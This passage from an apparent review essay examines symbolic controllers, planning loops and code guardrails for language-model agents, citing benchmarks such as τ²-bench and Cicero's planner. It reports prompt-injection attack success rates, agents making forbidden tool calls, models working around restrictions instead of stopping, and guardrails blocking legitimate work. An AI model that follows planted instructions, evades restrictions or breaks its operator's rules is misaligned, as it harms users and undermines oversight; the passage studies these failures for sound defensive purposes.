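Many tasks have no fixed order of questions. For these, the controller can let the model propose one action at a time, in a looped version of "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". In the catalogue's example, the model has to tell an applicant, Nora, which documents a programme requires. It can propose three actions: look up the requirements, send Nora an offer of admission, or finish with an answer. The task permits only the first and the last. If the model proposes sending an offer, the controller refuses and includes the reason in its next request to the model. If the model proposes a look-up, the controller runs it and passes the result to the model.

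"Finish" is also only a proposal, because the controller counts the task as complete only if a look-up has succeeded. The task ends after at most four steps. But no rule in this small program compares the final answer with the look-up result, so the model could still list the wrong documents.

"Division by Competence" describes a controller that calls the language model only when its rules can't decide a case. In an example with three applicants, the rules admit one and reject another, but don't settle the case of Yara, who has a degree from Bologna and a 7.0 in IELTS. Only her file goes to the model, which rates admission as likely, unlikely or unclear. An admissions officer receives this opinion as a note and makes the decision. Handschuh and colleagues insist that the trigger must be a gap or conflict in the rules, or the model's measured precision on that task, and never the model's own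 confidence. When the model repeatedly gives the same opinion on the same kind of file, that opinion can become a draft rule for a person to adopt. The model's share of the work should then shrink over time, but Handschuh and colleagues have not yet measured this.

A symbolic controller can combine fixed rules with a language model's verdict, as in the pattern "Fail-Safe Union". In payment screening, the rules cover limits and blocked accounts, and the model is used to interpret text that the rules can't, such as the purpose line "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". The pattern ranks the outcomes as release, hold and block, and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. If the model doesn't answer, the controller treats the verdict as "hold", so an outage delays payments instead of letting a fraud through. Each added source brings its own false alarms, and the design would be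 a poor choice where the stricter outcome is itself harmful, such as holding back an emergency call.

### Propose, test, repair

When a controller rejects a proposal, it can also send the model a description of the error and prompt it for another. Researchers studied this loop closely in automated planning, the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the planner has to restack coloured blocks and may only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. Such plans are easy to check with a program called VAL, which simulates the actions one by one, tests whether each is possible at that point, and checks whether the goal holds at the end. VAL takes plans for problems written in PDDL, the field's standard formal language.

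Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out the loop in general form:

1. The controller sends the problem to the language model.
2. The model proposes a complete plan.
3. A set of checkers, called critics, examines it. Hard critics test correctness. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
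4. If all the hard critics pass the plan, the system can return it.
5. Otherwise, the controller merges the objections into a new prompt and goes back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

A system is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In LLM-Modulo, soundness comes from the hard critics. A weak model causes more failed rounds, but its invalid plans never leave the loop. Completeness depends on the model, because a critic can't approve a plan that the model never proposes. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the model proposes a valid plan in round *i* after failing in every earlier round. The probability that the loop succeeds within *k* rounds is then

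$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} (1 - q_i)$$

Ten rounds succeed 89% of the time if each round has a 20% chance of success, and never if that chance is zero. Either way, the loop never returns an invalid plan if the critics are correct. The feedback is meant to raise $q_i$, the chance of success in round $i$, because a model at temperature zero will mostly repeat itself if the prompt stays the same.

Having the model check its own work did not help at the time. Kambhampati and colleagues describe tests in which GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. The results got worse when GPT-4 checked its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them with wrong ones.

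Handschuh and colleagues cite the loop's best-known result as a rise in executable plans from about 12% to 82% in one planning domain. The two figures come from different sets of problems. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 alone produced valid plans for about 12% of problems on average across several domains, but for 34% in Blocksworld. They then took 50 Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed and let VAL report the errors for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, which is the 82%, after an average of 3.68 rounds of feedback. They did the same in Logistics, where trucks and planes deliver packages, and in a disguised Blocksworld, where "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". If the 50 failures in each domain were typical, the totals work out as follows:

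| Domain | GPT-4 alone | Failed problems solved with feedback | Implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34% | 41 of 50 | 88% |
| Logistics | 14% | 35 of 50 | 74% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 5 of 50 | 14% |

So the improvement in Blocksworld was still large, probably from about 34% to 88%. The disguised version shows how much the loop depends on the model. The new names don't affect VAL, but GPT-4 rarely came up with a plan worth correcting.

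A symbolic planner can also repair the model's plans. Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4's plans to LPG, a conventional planner that starts from a draft and removes its flaws. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's draft and 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. In the disguised version of Blocksworld, starting from GPT-4's draft did not reduce the number of search steps.

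*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) applied the loop to everyday scheduling. With ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56% to 83% at finding meeting times in several people's calendars, and from 3% to 40% at planning trips through several cities. The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the model had up to ten tries at the test that determined its score.

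The guarantee also covers only what the critics test. One task was to meet as many friends as possible in a day. Its critic, as Gundawar and colleagues describe it, checked whether each meeting was feasible, so it would have passed a schedule with a single feasible meeting.

Handschuh and colleagues use the same loop, which they call "Critique and Repair", for any reply that rules can check. When a model drafted a rule without its final full stop, the loop returned the draft with the checker's message, and the second draft passed every test case. The loop stops after a fixed number of attempts, or sooner if the same error message comes back twice. Messages that state the remedy work better than those that only report an error, such as "expected ';'". The controller never silently corrects a reply by guesswork, even to read "ja" as "yes". These checks miss replies that are plausible and well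 formed but wrong.

### What newer models can plan alone

Some language models can now plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in older tests. Without any tools, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360. The best of three conventional planners, with half an hour per problem, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none.

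Disguising the problems now lowers scores less than it used to. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 problems, although GPT-5 fell to 152. In its written reasoning, Gemini recognised four of the eight domains from their structure alone, so its training may have helped there. In the other four, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it did with the original names.

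*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 97% of the time on PlanBench, an older and easier set of problems. Adding a symbolic pipeline barely changed its success rate, but still helped GPT-5.4 and several smaller models.

A checker is useful even for the strongest of these models. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems, and a plan can read well and still be wrong, so Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check the plans. Models can also do very well when a checker gives them feedback. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the early reasoning model o1-preview solved 98.2% of a harder set of Blocksworld problems within seven rounds.

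If a problem is already written in PDDL, a conventional planner may be the better choice. It runs on one processor core, often for only a few seconds, while language models need clusters of specialised chips. In Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration vehicles, each of the three conventional planners solved at least 28 of 45 problems, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16. The models' main advantage is with requests in ordinary language that nobody has formalised.

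### A cognitive architecture in charge

A planning loop handles one problem and stops, but a household robot needs a controller that also keeps a record of where the knives are and what happened yesterday. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes the cognitive architecture Soar as that controller, with a robot chef as the example.

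In each cycle, Soar takes in information, proposes possible steps, selects one, applies it and sends out the result. Its long-term memory has separate stores for skills, facts and past events. In the proposed robot, the Soar agent coordinates everything. The language model translates a person's words into symbols that the agent can process, translates the agent's symbols back into words, and supplies common-sense knowledge. Before acting on the model's reply, the agent can compare it with its own memory or ask the person to confirm it.

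In August 2025, Lindes and Skiker ran three small ChatGPT experiments to test the parts of this design that involve the language model. They had not yet connected the model to a working robot.

In their first experiment, Lindes and Skiker gave ChatGPT a list of which cabinets, drawers and appliances were next to each other, and asked it to identify objects from ten descriptions. Over eight versions of the prompt, it got 55 of 80 answers right. It always found "the drawer next to the fridge", but it missed "the second cabinet to the left of the microwave" in six of the eight versions. Lindes and Skiker conclude that they had given the model too much of the reasoning to do. They suggest that it should only translate a description into logical operations, such as "start at the microwave, go left, take the second cabinet", and that the Soar agent should carry them out.

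In the second experiment, ChatGPT had to choose where to store things. Most of its answers were sensible, but it put the potatoes in the fridge and classed a house plant as perishable food. It often answered "drawers" without specifying which drawer. The robot could correct such answers by recalling where it had found the object before, or by asking its owner.

In the third experiment, ChatGPT translated a recipe for scrambled eggs into short commands from a fixed list. After two changes to the prompt, it produced 28 commands that Lindes and Skiker considered mostly easy for the agent to understand. But the recipe's "pinch of salt" had become "Pick up salt. Put down salt in bowl." The list had no way to express a small amount. A robot that followed these commands literally might put the whole salt cellar in the bowl, and a check on the form of the commands would not detect the error.

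*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system built on Soar. When the agent's own rules can't settle what to do, which Soar's designers call an impasse, it sends a description of the problem to the language model. It then turns the model's solution into a permanent rule, so it consults the model less often, but a wrong answer could also become permanent. "Division by Competence" guards against that by having a person adopt each new rule.

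### What a controller costs

A controller multiplies the number of model calls. Each attempt in the admissions flow takes two calls, one to phrase the question and one to judge the answer, so a conversation with two questions needs four to ten calls, not counting repairs. But each call is short, and in Handschuh and colleagues' longest test interviews the hybrid cost about as much as a model working alone.

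Somebody also has to write the steps, criteria, permitted actions and checks, though language models can do some of this. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write critics for their scheduling tasks, and after small corrections these critics performed as well as the existing ones. But the loop's guarantee depends entirely on its critics, so a person has to examine them especially carefully.

A fixed flow can also be tiresome to use. An applicant might immediately say, "Business Innovation, and I have a C1 certificate." The admissions flow, as written, would still ask which certificate they hold.

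Every branch depends on the judge's reading, which is harder to make reliable than the rules. Judges have known biases. Handschuh and colleagues cite a finding by Zheng and others that a strong model, asked to compare two answers, gave a consistent verdict only about two thirds of the time when the answers were swapped. A rule can require the judge to decide in both orders and treat any disagreement as "unclear", though this takes another call.

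When Handschuh and colleagues tested the hybrid on a telephone-triage flow, all its initial errors had a single cause in the judge. They found the cause by reading the recorded verdicts and reasons, and corrected it in one place. Until then, the hybrid had applied its rules exactly as written to each wrong verdict.

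## Do rules make a model's behaviour more predictable and better aligned?

A hybrid can apply its rules perfectly and still give a wrong answer, as the triage flow did when its judge misread a caller. Only experiments can show whether rules improve behaviour overall, and they have to measure two kinds of predictability as well as alignment. A system may be predictable because it never does certain things, or because the same request leads to the same outcome each time. Alignment is broader, because an aligned system does what people want from it even in cases nobody wrote a rule for.

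### Rules in the prompt and rules in code

Hong and colleagues tested guardrails on working agents, using only the requirements that code can enforce, about three quarters of the total. The agents handled 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench, 100 requests to an in-car assistant and 300 tasks with medical records. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt. In one condition, guardrails also rejected any tool call that broke an enforceable requirement, while in the other, the same checks only recorded violations.

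| Tasks and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrail | Success, no guardrail | Success with guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The medical agents in the table had eight purpose-built tools. When they had to write their own web requests instead, they broke a rule in 39% of tasks. In another 50 tasks, the simulated user tried to provoke a violation, and the rates rose to 62% with the tools and 78% without them.

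With guardrails, the violation rate was zero everywhere, as it would be for any model, because the guardrail blocks exactly what the experiment counts as a violation. The experiment's actual findings are how often models break rules in their prompts and how task success changes when code stops them.

Success rose in every row, but the airline gains may be due to chance. With guardrails, GPT-4o completed six more of the 50 airline tasks and GPT-5 completed one more. The in-car and medical gains are statistically significant, although the medical agents that wrote their own web requests already succeeded in 64% of tasks. Guardrails therefore seem unlikely to make agents much less useful, but a small loss could go unnoticed in 50 tasks.

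The violation counts are also inexact. Some guarded tools need an extra detail, such as the customer's ID for a cancellation. To check an unguarded agent's call, Hong and colleagues paused the agent, asked it to repeat the call with the extra detail, and then let it continue as before. They counted a violation if the agent could not supply the detail, and recorded the result as unknown if it would not repeat the call. GPT-5 had unknown results in 10% of the airline tasks, so its violation rate on the airline tasks could be as high as 30%.

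Blocking an agent's actions could help it succeed. Hong and colleagues read the recorded conversations and suggest that an unguarded agent makes the forbidden change and ends with the wrong result, while a guarded one gets an error message that explains the problem and can try something else.

### What happens after a refusal

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested how much that explanation matters. They wrote the enforceable parts of τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom policies as 45 rules in Lean, a programming language that can check proofs. They also proved that their guard admits a call only if the rules, as written, allow it. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without a guard, with a guard that reported only that a call had not run, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a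 hint.

Sankar and colleagues found that, without a guard, at least 33 forbidden calls ran and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). Hong and colleagues found a much higher rate, 20%, for GPT-5, a much stronger model. This is probably because they counted every task in which any guardrail would have been triggered, while Sankar and colleagues counted only forbidden calls that succeeded and changed something. Sankar and colleagues' guard stopped 1,702 calls, but many were harmless, such as attempts to use tools that belonged to the customer's phone.

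Task success fell from 72.7% without a guard to 68.9% with unexplained refusals, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.007). With explained refusals it was 70.9%, not clearly different from either figure. Explanations did help agents recover from refusals. With them, agents later completed 48 of the refused actions properly, compared with 34 without. Those 48 were only 9% of the actions refused, though many of the others should never have gone ahead.

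In the same team's second experiment, badly fitting rules blocked legitimate work as well as attacks. The experiment used DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a request or in data that the agent reads. The rules let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the attacker wrote to the agent, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. But success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of them required changes to records. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely required changes, their success rate stayed at 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The loss elsewhere came from withholding permissions that the work required, not from checking the agents' calls.

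### Telling the model and stopping the model

A prompt can state a rule, a program can remind the model of it at the right moment, or a program can enforce it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares these options using simulated procurement projects, in which the agent must carry out each step once unless the user tells it to repeat a step.

In one conversation, the agent had already obtained an insurance certificate when the user mentioned the insurance again, giving a new order number but no instruction to repeat the step. The agent should only have confirmed that the step was done. Qwen3-235B, running without step-by-step reasoning, booked the insurance a second time. It made the same mistake when an accurate checklist in its prompt marked the step as done. It answered correctly only when a program worked out what the record implied for this request and supplied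 the conclusion that the step was already complete.

The model completed 38% of projects without error when it had only the conversation to go on. This rose to 55% with the checklist, 84% with a specific instruction at each turn, and 98% when the program also refused wrong bookings. When the model reasoned before each reply, the gaps shrank, and adding refusals was no longer significantly better than giving instructions alone.

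These projects suit a program well because there is a record of whether each step is done. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, a gate built from the policy raised the same model's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to a smaller model with 35 billion parameters, which rarely broke the policy and failed for other reasons. On PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act, the smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone. The program had to guess whether the cue had occurred, and when it enforced a wrong guess, the model had no chance to correct it.

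These results concern forbidden or mistaken acts and provide less evidence about whether a system gives the same outcome each time. According to the leaderboard of CAR-bench, the source of the in-car tasks, GPT-5.2 solves 68% of tasks on a single try but only 53% on all three of three tries. If its tries were independent and every task equally hard, the second figure would be about 31% (0.68³), so the model reliably succeeds on some tasks, reliably fails on others, and varies on the rest. A guardrail can block a forbidden outcome, but the model may still offer one customer a cabin upgrade and transfer the next to a human colleague. Sankar and colleagues ran each task once per condition in their main experiment, so it can't show whether a guard makes repeated runs agree more often.

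### Long lists of rules

A controller that picks every step should make outcomes more repeatable, and Handschuh and colleagues found that one had a clear advantage on long protocols. They invented intake interviews with 4 to 96 questions, in which fixed rules turn the answers into a decision. The hybrid system, which used the controller, decided all 770 of its interviews correctly. A reasoning model that applied the same rules from its prompt got at least 58 of 60 interviews right at each length up to 48 questions, but 39 of 60 at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. They classed 45 of its 50 errors at those two lengths as unsafe.

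The hybrid's 770 runs without an error suggest an error rate below roughly 0.4%, but only for interviews like these. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no error in *n* runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The correct decision in an invented protocol is presumably whatever its rules imply, so the hybrid had to be right whenever its judge interpreted the answers correctly. Real callers' answers may be harder to interpret than simulated ones.

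The controller also reduces the demands on the model. With reasoning switched off, the same model decided 10 of 30 interviews correctly on its own and all 30 in the hybrid. Among six models that can run on an organisation's own computers, one with 9 billion parameters was good enough for single decisions in the hybrid, but none, up to 70 billion parameters, was good enough alone.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) suggests why length matters so much. It gave models 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy, and asked which rules the chatbot had broken. The first version had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29. The third had about 33 rules, written in invented terms so that models could not rely on prior knowledge of safety. GPT-5.5 named exactly the right set of broken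 rules in 54.0% of cases with the first version, 35.3% with the second and 12.9% with the third. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the first and third versions.

These percentages look worse than the underlying skill, because a single mistake spoils the whole answer. If a model judges each of *n* rules correctly with probability *r*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the complete set right with probability

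$$r^n$$

For GPT-5.5, 54.0% over 16 rules and 35.3% over 29 rules both correspond to an *r* of about 96%. The fall between the first two versions could therefore come mostly from having more rules to judge, although Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the exceptions and conditions. In the third version, *r* drops to about 94%, so the invented terms seem to make each rule harder to judge.

Exceptions still caused most of the errors in the second version for most models. A typical mistake was to apply an exception because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. An airline's model, for example, might treat a cancellation as one for illness because the customer mentioned a doctor's appointment.

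The models tested in *SafePyramid* judged finished conversations and did not act, so the results apply more directly to an airline's neural guardrail than to its agent. Other language models set the answer key by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the answers they checked, but some of the tested models' apparent mistakes may still be errors in the key.

### When the model alone does as well

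Rules did not help in every comparison that Handschuh and colleagues made. In the telephone-triage test, with 14 simulated callers, the model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs and the hybrid in 243. After the researchers corrected the fault in the judge, the hybrid was right in 278. Because a system may do better on the cases used to repair it, they also tested the hybrid on new callers, and it was right in 199 of 200 runs. The two designs were then about equally accurate, and the hybrid was cheaper per call.

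When reviewing five tidy documents, the model alone got all 12 runs right, at well under half the hybrid's cost and in a third of the time. With a larger collection of 100 agreements, the model alone answered questions about single agreements correctly but failed all six times when asked to list every agreement that met some condition. In the hybrid, the model first extracted facts from every document and the rules then compiled the lists, and all ten answers were correct. The extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so the hybrid would have to answer at least 37 questions to be cheaper, though a cheaper list may be of no use if entries are missing.

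A rule can also make a weak model worse. When a model with 8 billion parameters had to support every value with a word-for-word quotation, the hybrid extracted 45% of values correctly, compared with 60% for the model alone. The model had often found the right value but copied the quotation incorrectly, so the rule rejected the value.

Handschuh and colleagues fixed the designs and criteria of these studies before running them, which makes it harder to select favourable results. But they tested their own rule engine, mostly with invented protocols and one family of models. The hybrid starts to perform better at 64 questions, but that exact number may not hold for another model or a real clinic. It is more plausible that a similar point exists for any model that makes occasional mistakes, because the chance of at least one mistake grows with every rule the model has to apply.

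### What seven airline failures can show

Winikoff draws a stronger conclusion from less evidence. He found seven failures in 50 of Qwen3's airline conversations, and three of those failures involved misapplied policy. From this he concludes that agents controlled only by a language model perform inadequately. He also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed on the same three policy cases, so the errors were not limited to one model.

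The 50 conversations were the ones that the benchmark's website happened to display, and they probably make Qwen3 look better than it was. Qwen3 failed in seven of them, a success rate of 86%, but its overall score was 71%. That score implies about 58 failures across all 200 conversations, with about 51 in the 150 that Winikoff left for later. It is not known how many of those 51 failures broke the policy.

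Other failures may be marking errors. Winikoff doubted the marking of one of the seven, and such errors are common in this family of tests. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. According to *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the page for the 26 remaining tasks, some of the discarded answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids cancelling. A model that obeyed the policy would have failed those tasks, and a guardrail that enforced the policy would have made them impossible to pass.

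Winikoff predicted that simple checks would easily avoid the policy errors, but he did not build a hybrid to test this. In later experiments, a check did stop forbidden calls, but its effect on success in airline tasks ranged from 0 to 15 percentage points. Winikoff's cases support the narrower conclusion that capable models sometimes break an explicit rule that a few lines of code could check. He did not measure how many errors the airline can tolerate or how often its human clerks make them, and both are needed to judge whether the models are inadequate.

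### Will stronger models make external rules unnecessary?

The violation rate in the table above fell from 52% with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5. The policy, prompt and tasks were the same for both, so the difference came from the model. This is an argument for waiting for better models, since violations would soon be rare if each new generation more than halved the rate.

Some agents already comply almost fully with policy on the airline tasks. *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, another page of the Princeton leaderboard, reports policy-compliance scores between 0.78 and 0.99 for eleven agents on the 26 cleaned tasks. Agents that solve more tasks mostly comply more too, but the most compliant agent, with a score of 0.99, solved 78.5% of the tasks, while the most accurate solved 83.1% and scored 0.98 for compliance.

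Overall success rates are a poor guide to how often the best models still break rules. GPT-5.1 led the airline tasks on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page on 20 November 2026 with 80.0%, about a year after its release. If newer models can't beat that score, faulty tasks may be part of the reason. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports that strong models score substantially higher on tasks after it repaired their faults, although they tend to do slightly worse in Japanese on the tasks it left unchanged.

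Claude Opus 4.6 solves 80% of the basic in-car tasks on all three tries, up from 66% for GPT-5, but only 46% of those with an ambiguous request.

Hong and colleagues accept that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but argue that a lower error rate is not a guarantee, and that a company that could lose its patient database in a single incident needs to rule that incident out. Testing alone can hardly do this. By the same arithmetic as for the intake interviews, the company would need about three million test runs without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate of such incidents is below one in a million. A gate in front of the database doesn't need this testing, provided that there is no other way to reach the database.

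Test runs with ordinary customers are also weak evidence of how a model will respond to attackers, who search for the rare request that works. Making a model more capable can even help attackers. Among the unguarded models that Sankar and colleagues tested, the success rate of direct attacks rose from 46.7% for the smallest to 74.4% for the one with 9 billion parameters, perhaps because a more capable model follows the attacker's instructions better. The rate fell to 40.3% for the largest model, which came from a newer release, so vulnerability does not always increase with size. Capable models can also work around restrictions without an attacker's help, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its own models had done so instead of stopping.

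The reply has a weakness of its own, since a guardrail that almost never has a violation to stop can still block legitimate requests by mistake. Let *v* be the probability that the model attempts a forbidden act on a given request, and *H* the harm this would do. Let *f* be the probability that the guardrail wrongly blocks a legitimate act, and *L* the loss from that. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the guardrail is worth having if

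$$v H > f L$$

Suppose the guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of requests. If the model attempts a forbidden act on 20% of requests, the guardrail prevents more harm than it causes as long as a violation does more than a twentieth of the harm of a wrongful refusal. If the model improves and attempts one on only 0.1%, a violation has to be more than ten times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. Leaking a patient database is easily that harmful, but wrongly changing a ticket may not be.

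Better models will therefore probably make external rules against minor, reversible mistakes unnecessary. For irreversible acts, a simple and accurate check will be worth having as long as the model's failure rate is above zero or unknown. For the quarter of requirements that code couldn't enforce, Hong and colleagues suggest only a better model or a neural guardrail, or else rewriting the requirement or redesigning the agent.

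### Does obeying the rules amount to alignment?

In the airline experiment, GPT-5 with guardrails broke none of the enforceable rules but failed 30% of the tasks. *PolicyGuard (2026)* divides τ²-bench's 50 airline tasks into 24 that require a refusal and 26 that require a change to a booking. An agent that refused every request might therefore break no rules and pass nearly half the test, but fail every task that requires a change.

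Rules miss some harm because they cover only part of what an agent does. The guard used by Sankar and colleagues checked tool calls, so it could not stop a harmful reply. In attacks on customer-service and travel agents that aimed to cause harm through the text of a reply, it lowered the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. Some of the medical attacks that still succeeded made the agent give a false diagnosis or ignore a patient's allergies. In 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a refund. A perfect check on cancellations would not have prevented this, because the harm came from what the chatbot said.

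Rules can also forbid the right act. In the DTap experiment, the guard stopped medical agents from registering patients because nobody had given them permission to create a record. A programmer can fix that omission once somebody notices it. It is harder to decide what an agent should do when a deliberate rule seems wrong for the case at hand, as with the customer in serious difficulty who wants to change a basic economy ticket. Under LPS-Bench, a benchmark that Hong and colleagues reviewed, an agent is unsafe if it "adheres too rigidly to instructions while ignoring implicit intent". They object that when an agent updates medical records, following the explicit instruction may be better than guessing what the doctor meant.

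Each position is reasonable for some acts, because a wrong guess about a seat preference is easy to undo but one about a dose may not be. Where a wrong guess would be serious and someone is available to ask, a rule can block the change and pass the case to a supervisor, who may have the authority to make an exception. This preserves the guarantee about the agent and still gives the customer a chance, but it makes more work for people. The benefit also depends on handing over the right cases, and two of the seven failures that Winikoff found were needless transfers to a human colleague.

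Many expectations are not written down at all. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, expects an agent to refuse to forge a passport, although nothing in its instructions says that safety comes before obedience. Few people would quarrel with that. Other unwritten norms are less settled:

- MobileSafetyBench expects an agent to ask the user before it shares any private information, while MPCI expects it to share such information in "suitable" settings and withhold it in others, without saying which are which.
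- CRMArena-Pro, a test for sales assistants, contains two almost identical questions about whether a potential customer is worth pursuing. The agent should refuse one as a breach of privacy and answer the other.

No rule could satisfy both of the sales questions, and a model that gets both right may have done so by luck. Hong and colleagues conclude that organisations should write their expectations down as checkable rules and prefer agents with a narrow job, for which such rules are feasible. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, five of the 25 for specialised agents had checkable rules that applied across tasks, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did. The advice is sensible for an airline but offers little to someone who wants a general assistant, because nobody can list in advance everything such an assistant should refuse, or every occasion on which a good one would bend a rule.

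Even complete and accurate rules reflect the wishes of whoever wrote them. If a passenger doesn't know they qualify for a payment after a delay, an agent that obeys the airline's ban on offering compensation unasked won't tell them. The airline may be satisfied, but a passenger who learned of the rule would probably feel that the agent had not been on their side.

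## Can a symbolic model make a language model choose as people do?

Some of the airline's human clerks would probably tell that passenger about the payment anyway. To choose as they do, a system needs a model of human choice. Psychologists or engineers can write one as explicit rules and formulas, or a neural network can learn one from records of what people chose.

### Cicero's planner and its intents

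Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Cicero, a program Meta built in 2022, played the game, negotiating in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planner chose its moves and a language model wrote its messages.

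The planner controlled the messages through "intents", which listed Cicero's planned moves and the moves it sought from the player it was writing to. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with Italy's help, the language model might write to Italy, "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

The language model had to learn this connection from 12.9 million messages sent in online games, but the messages weren't labeled with intents. So the researchers trained another model to predict the two players' actions from their conversation so far. They labeled each message with this prediction and trained the language model to write the message from it. During play, the planner supplied the intent instead. Experts judged messages for 126 game situations. They found 76% consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model had only the conversation, 83% when it also had the state of the board, and 93%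 when it had the intent as well.

Cicero is a borderline symbolic agent. Its intents are symbolic, since each is a list of game orders that anyone who knows the game can read. Its planner also uses an explicit formula to search through possible moves, but the numbers in that formula come from neural networks that estimate how people will play and how good each position is. People can look up which move the planner ranked highest, but not why a network rated it so highly.

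### A choice rule anchored to human play

A program that learns Diplomacy only by playing against itself may develop habits that its human allies can't understand. A program that only imitates people tends to play worse than they do, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022). Cicero's planner used piKL, a compromise that rewards good moves and penalises departures from human play.

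Let $\tau(a)$ be the probability that an imitation of human players chooses act *a*, and $u(a)$ the act's expected value. The planner looks for the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The sum on the left is the average value of the player's choices. The one on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from human play, and λ sets how much it counts. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one act to another can't improve the total, so the derivative must be the same for every act:

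$$u(a) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)} - \lambda = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{u(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people hold their position 70% of the time and attack 30%. Suppose also that holding is worth 0 and attacking is worth 1. For λ = 1, the weights are 0.7 for holding and 0.3 × *e* ≈ 0.815 for attacking. Dividing each weight by their sum gives 0.46 for holding and 0.54 for attacking.

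| λ | Hold | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

A large λ keeps the choices close to human play, while a small one nearly always leads to the better action. In Diplomacy, a move's value also depends on what the other players do, so the planner repeats the calculation for the players until their predicted choices settle.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues had tested the rule before Cicero, in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021). They found that search with this penalty predicted human moves in chess and Go better than imitation alone, and also played better. In Diplomacy without messages, it predicted human moves as well as imitation did and played much better. So an explicit planner can improve on human play without becoming less human-like, at least in games where "better" has a clear definition.

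Cicero applied the rule mainly to other players. For its own move, it chose the one with the highest $u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a)$, with λ at only 0.003. If people make one move 100 times as often as another, the rarer move scores only 0.003 × log 100, or about 0.014, lower, so Cicero prefers it if its expected value is higher by more than that. Bakhtin and colleagues wanted Cicero to be able to depart from the most likely human move when that move was poor. Cicero was therefore built to predict people accurately, but to choose as they do only when this lowered its expected value very little.

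### Did Cicero cooperate?

Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The organisers had not told players that one of their opponents was a program, and only one player voiced a suspicion, after a game.

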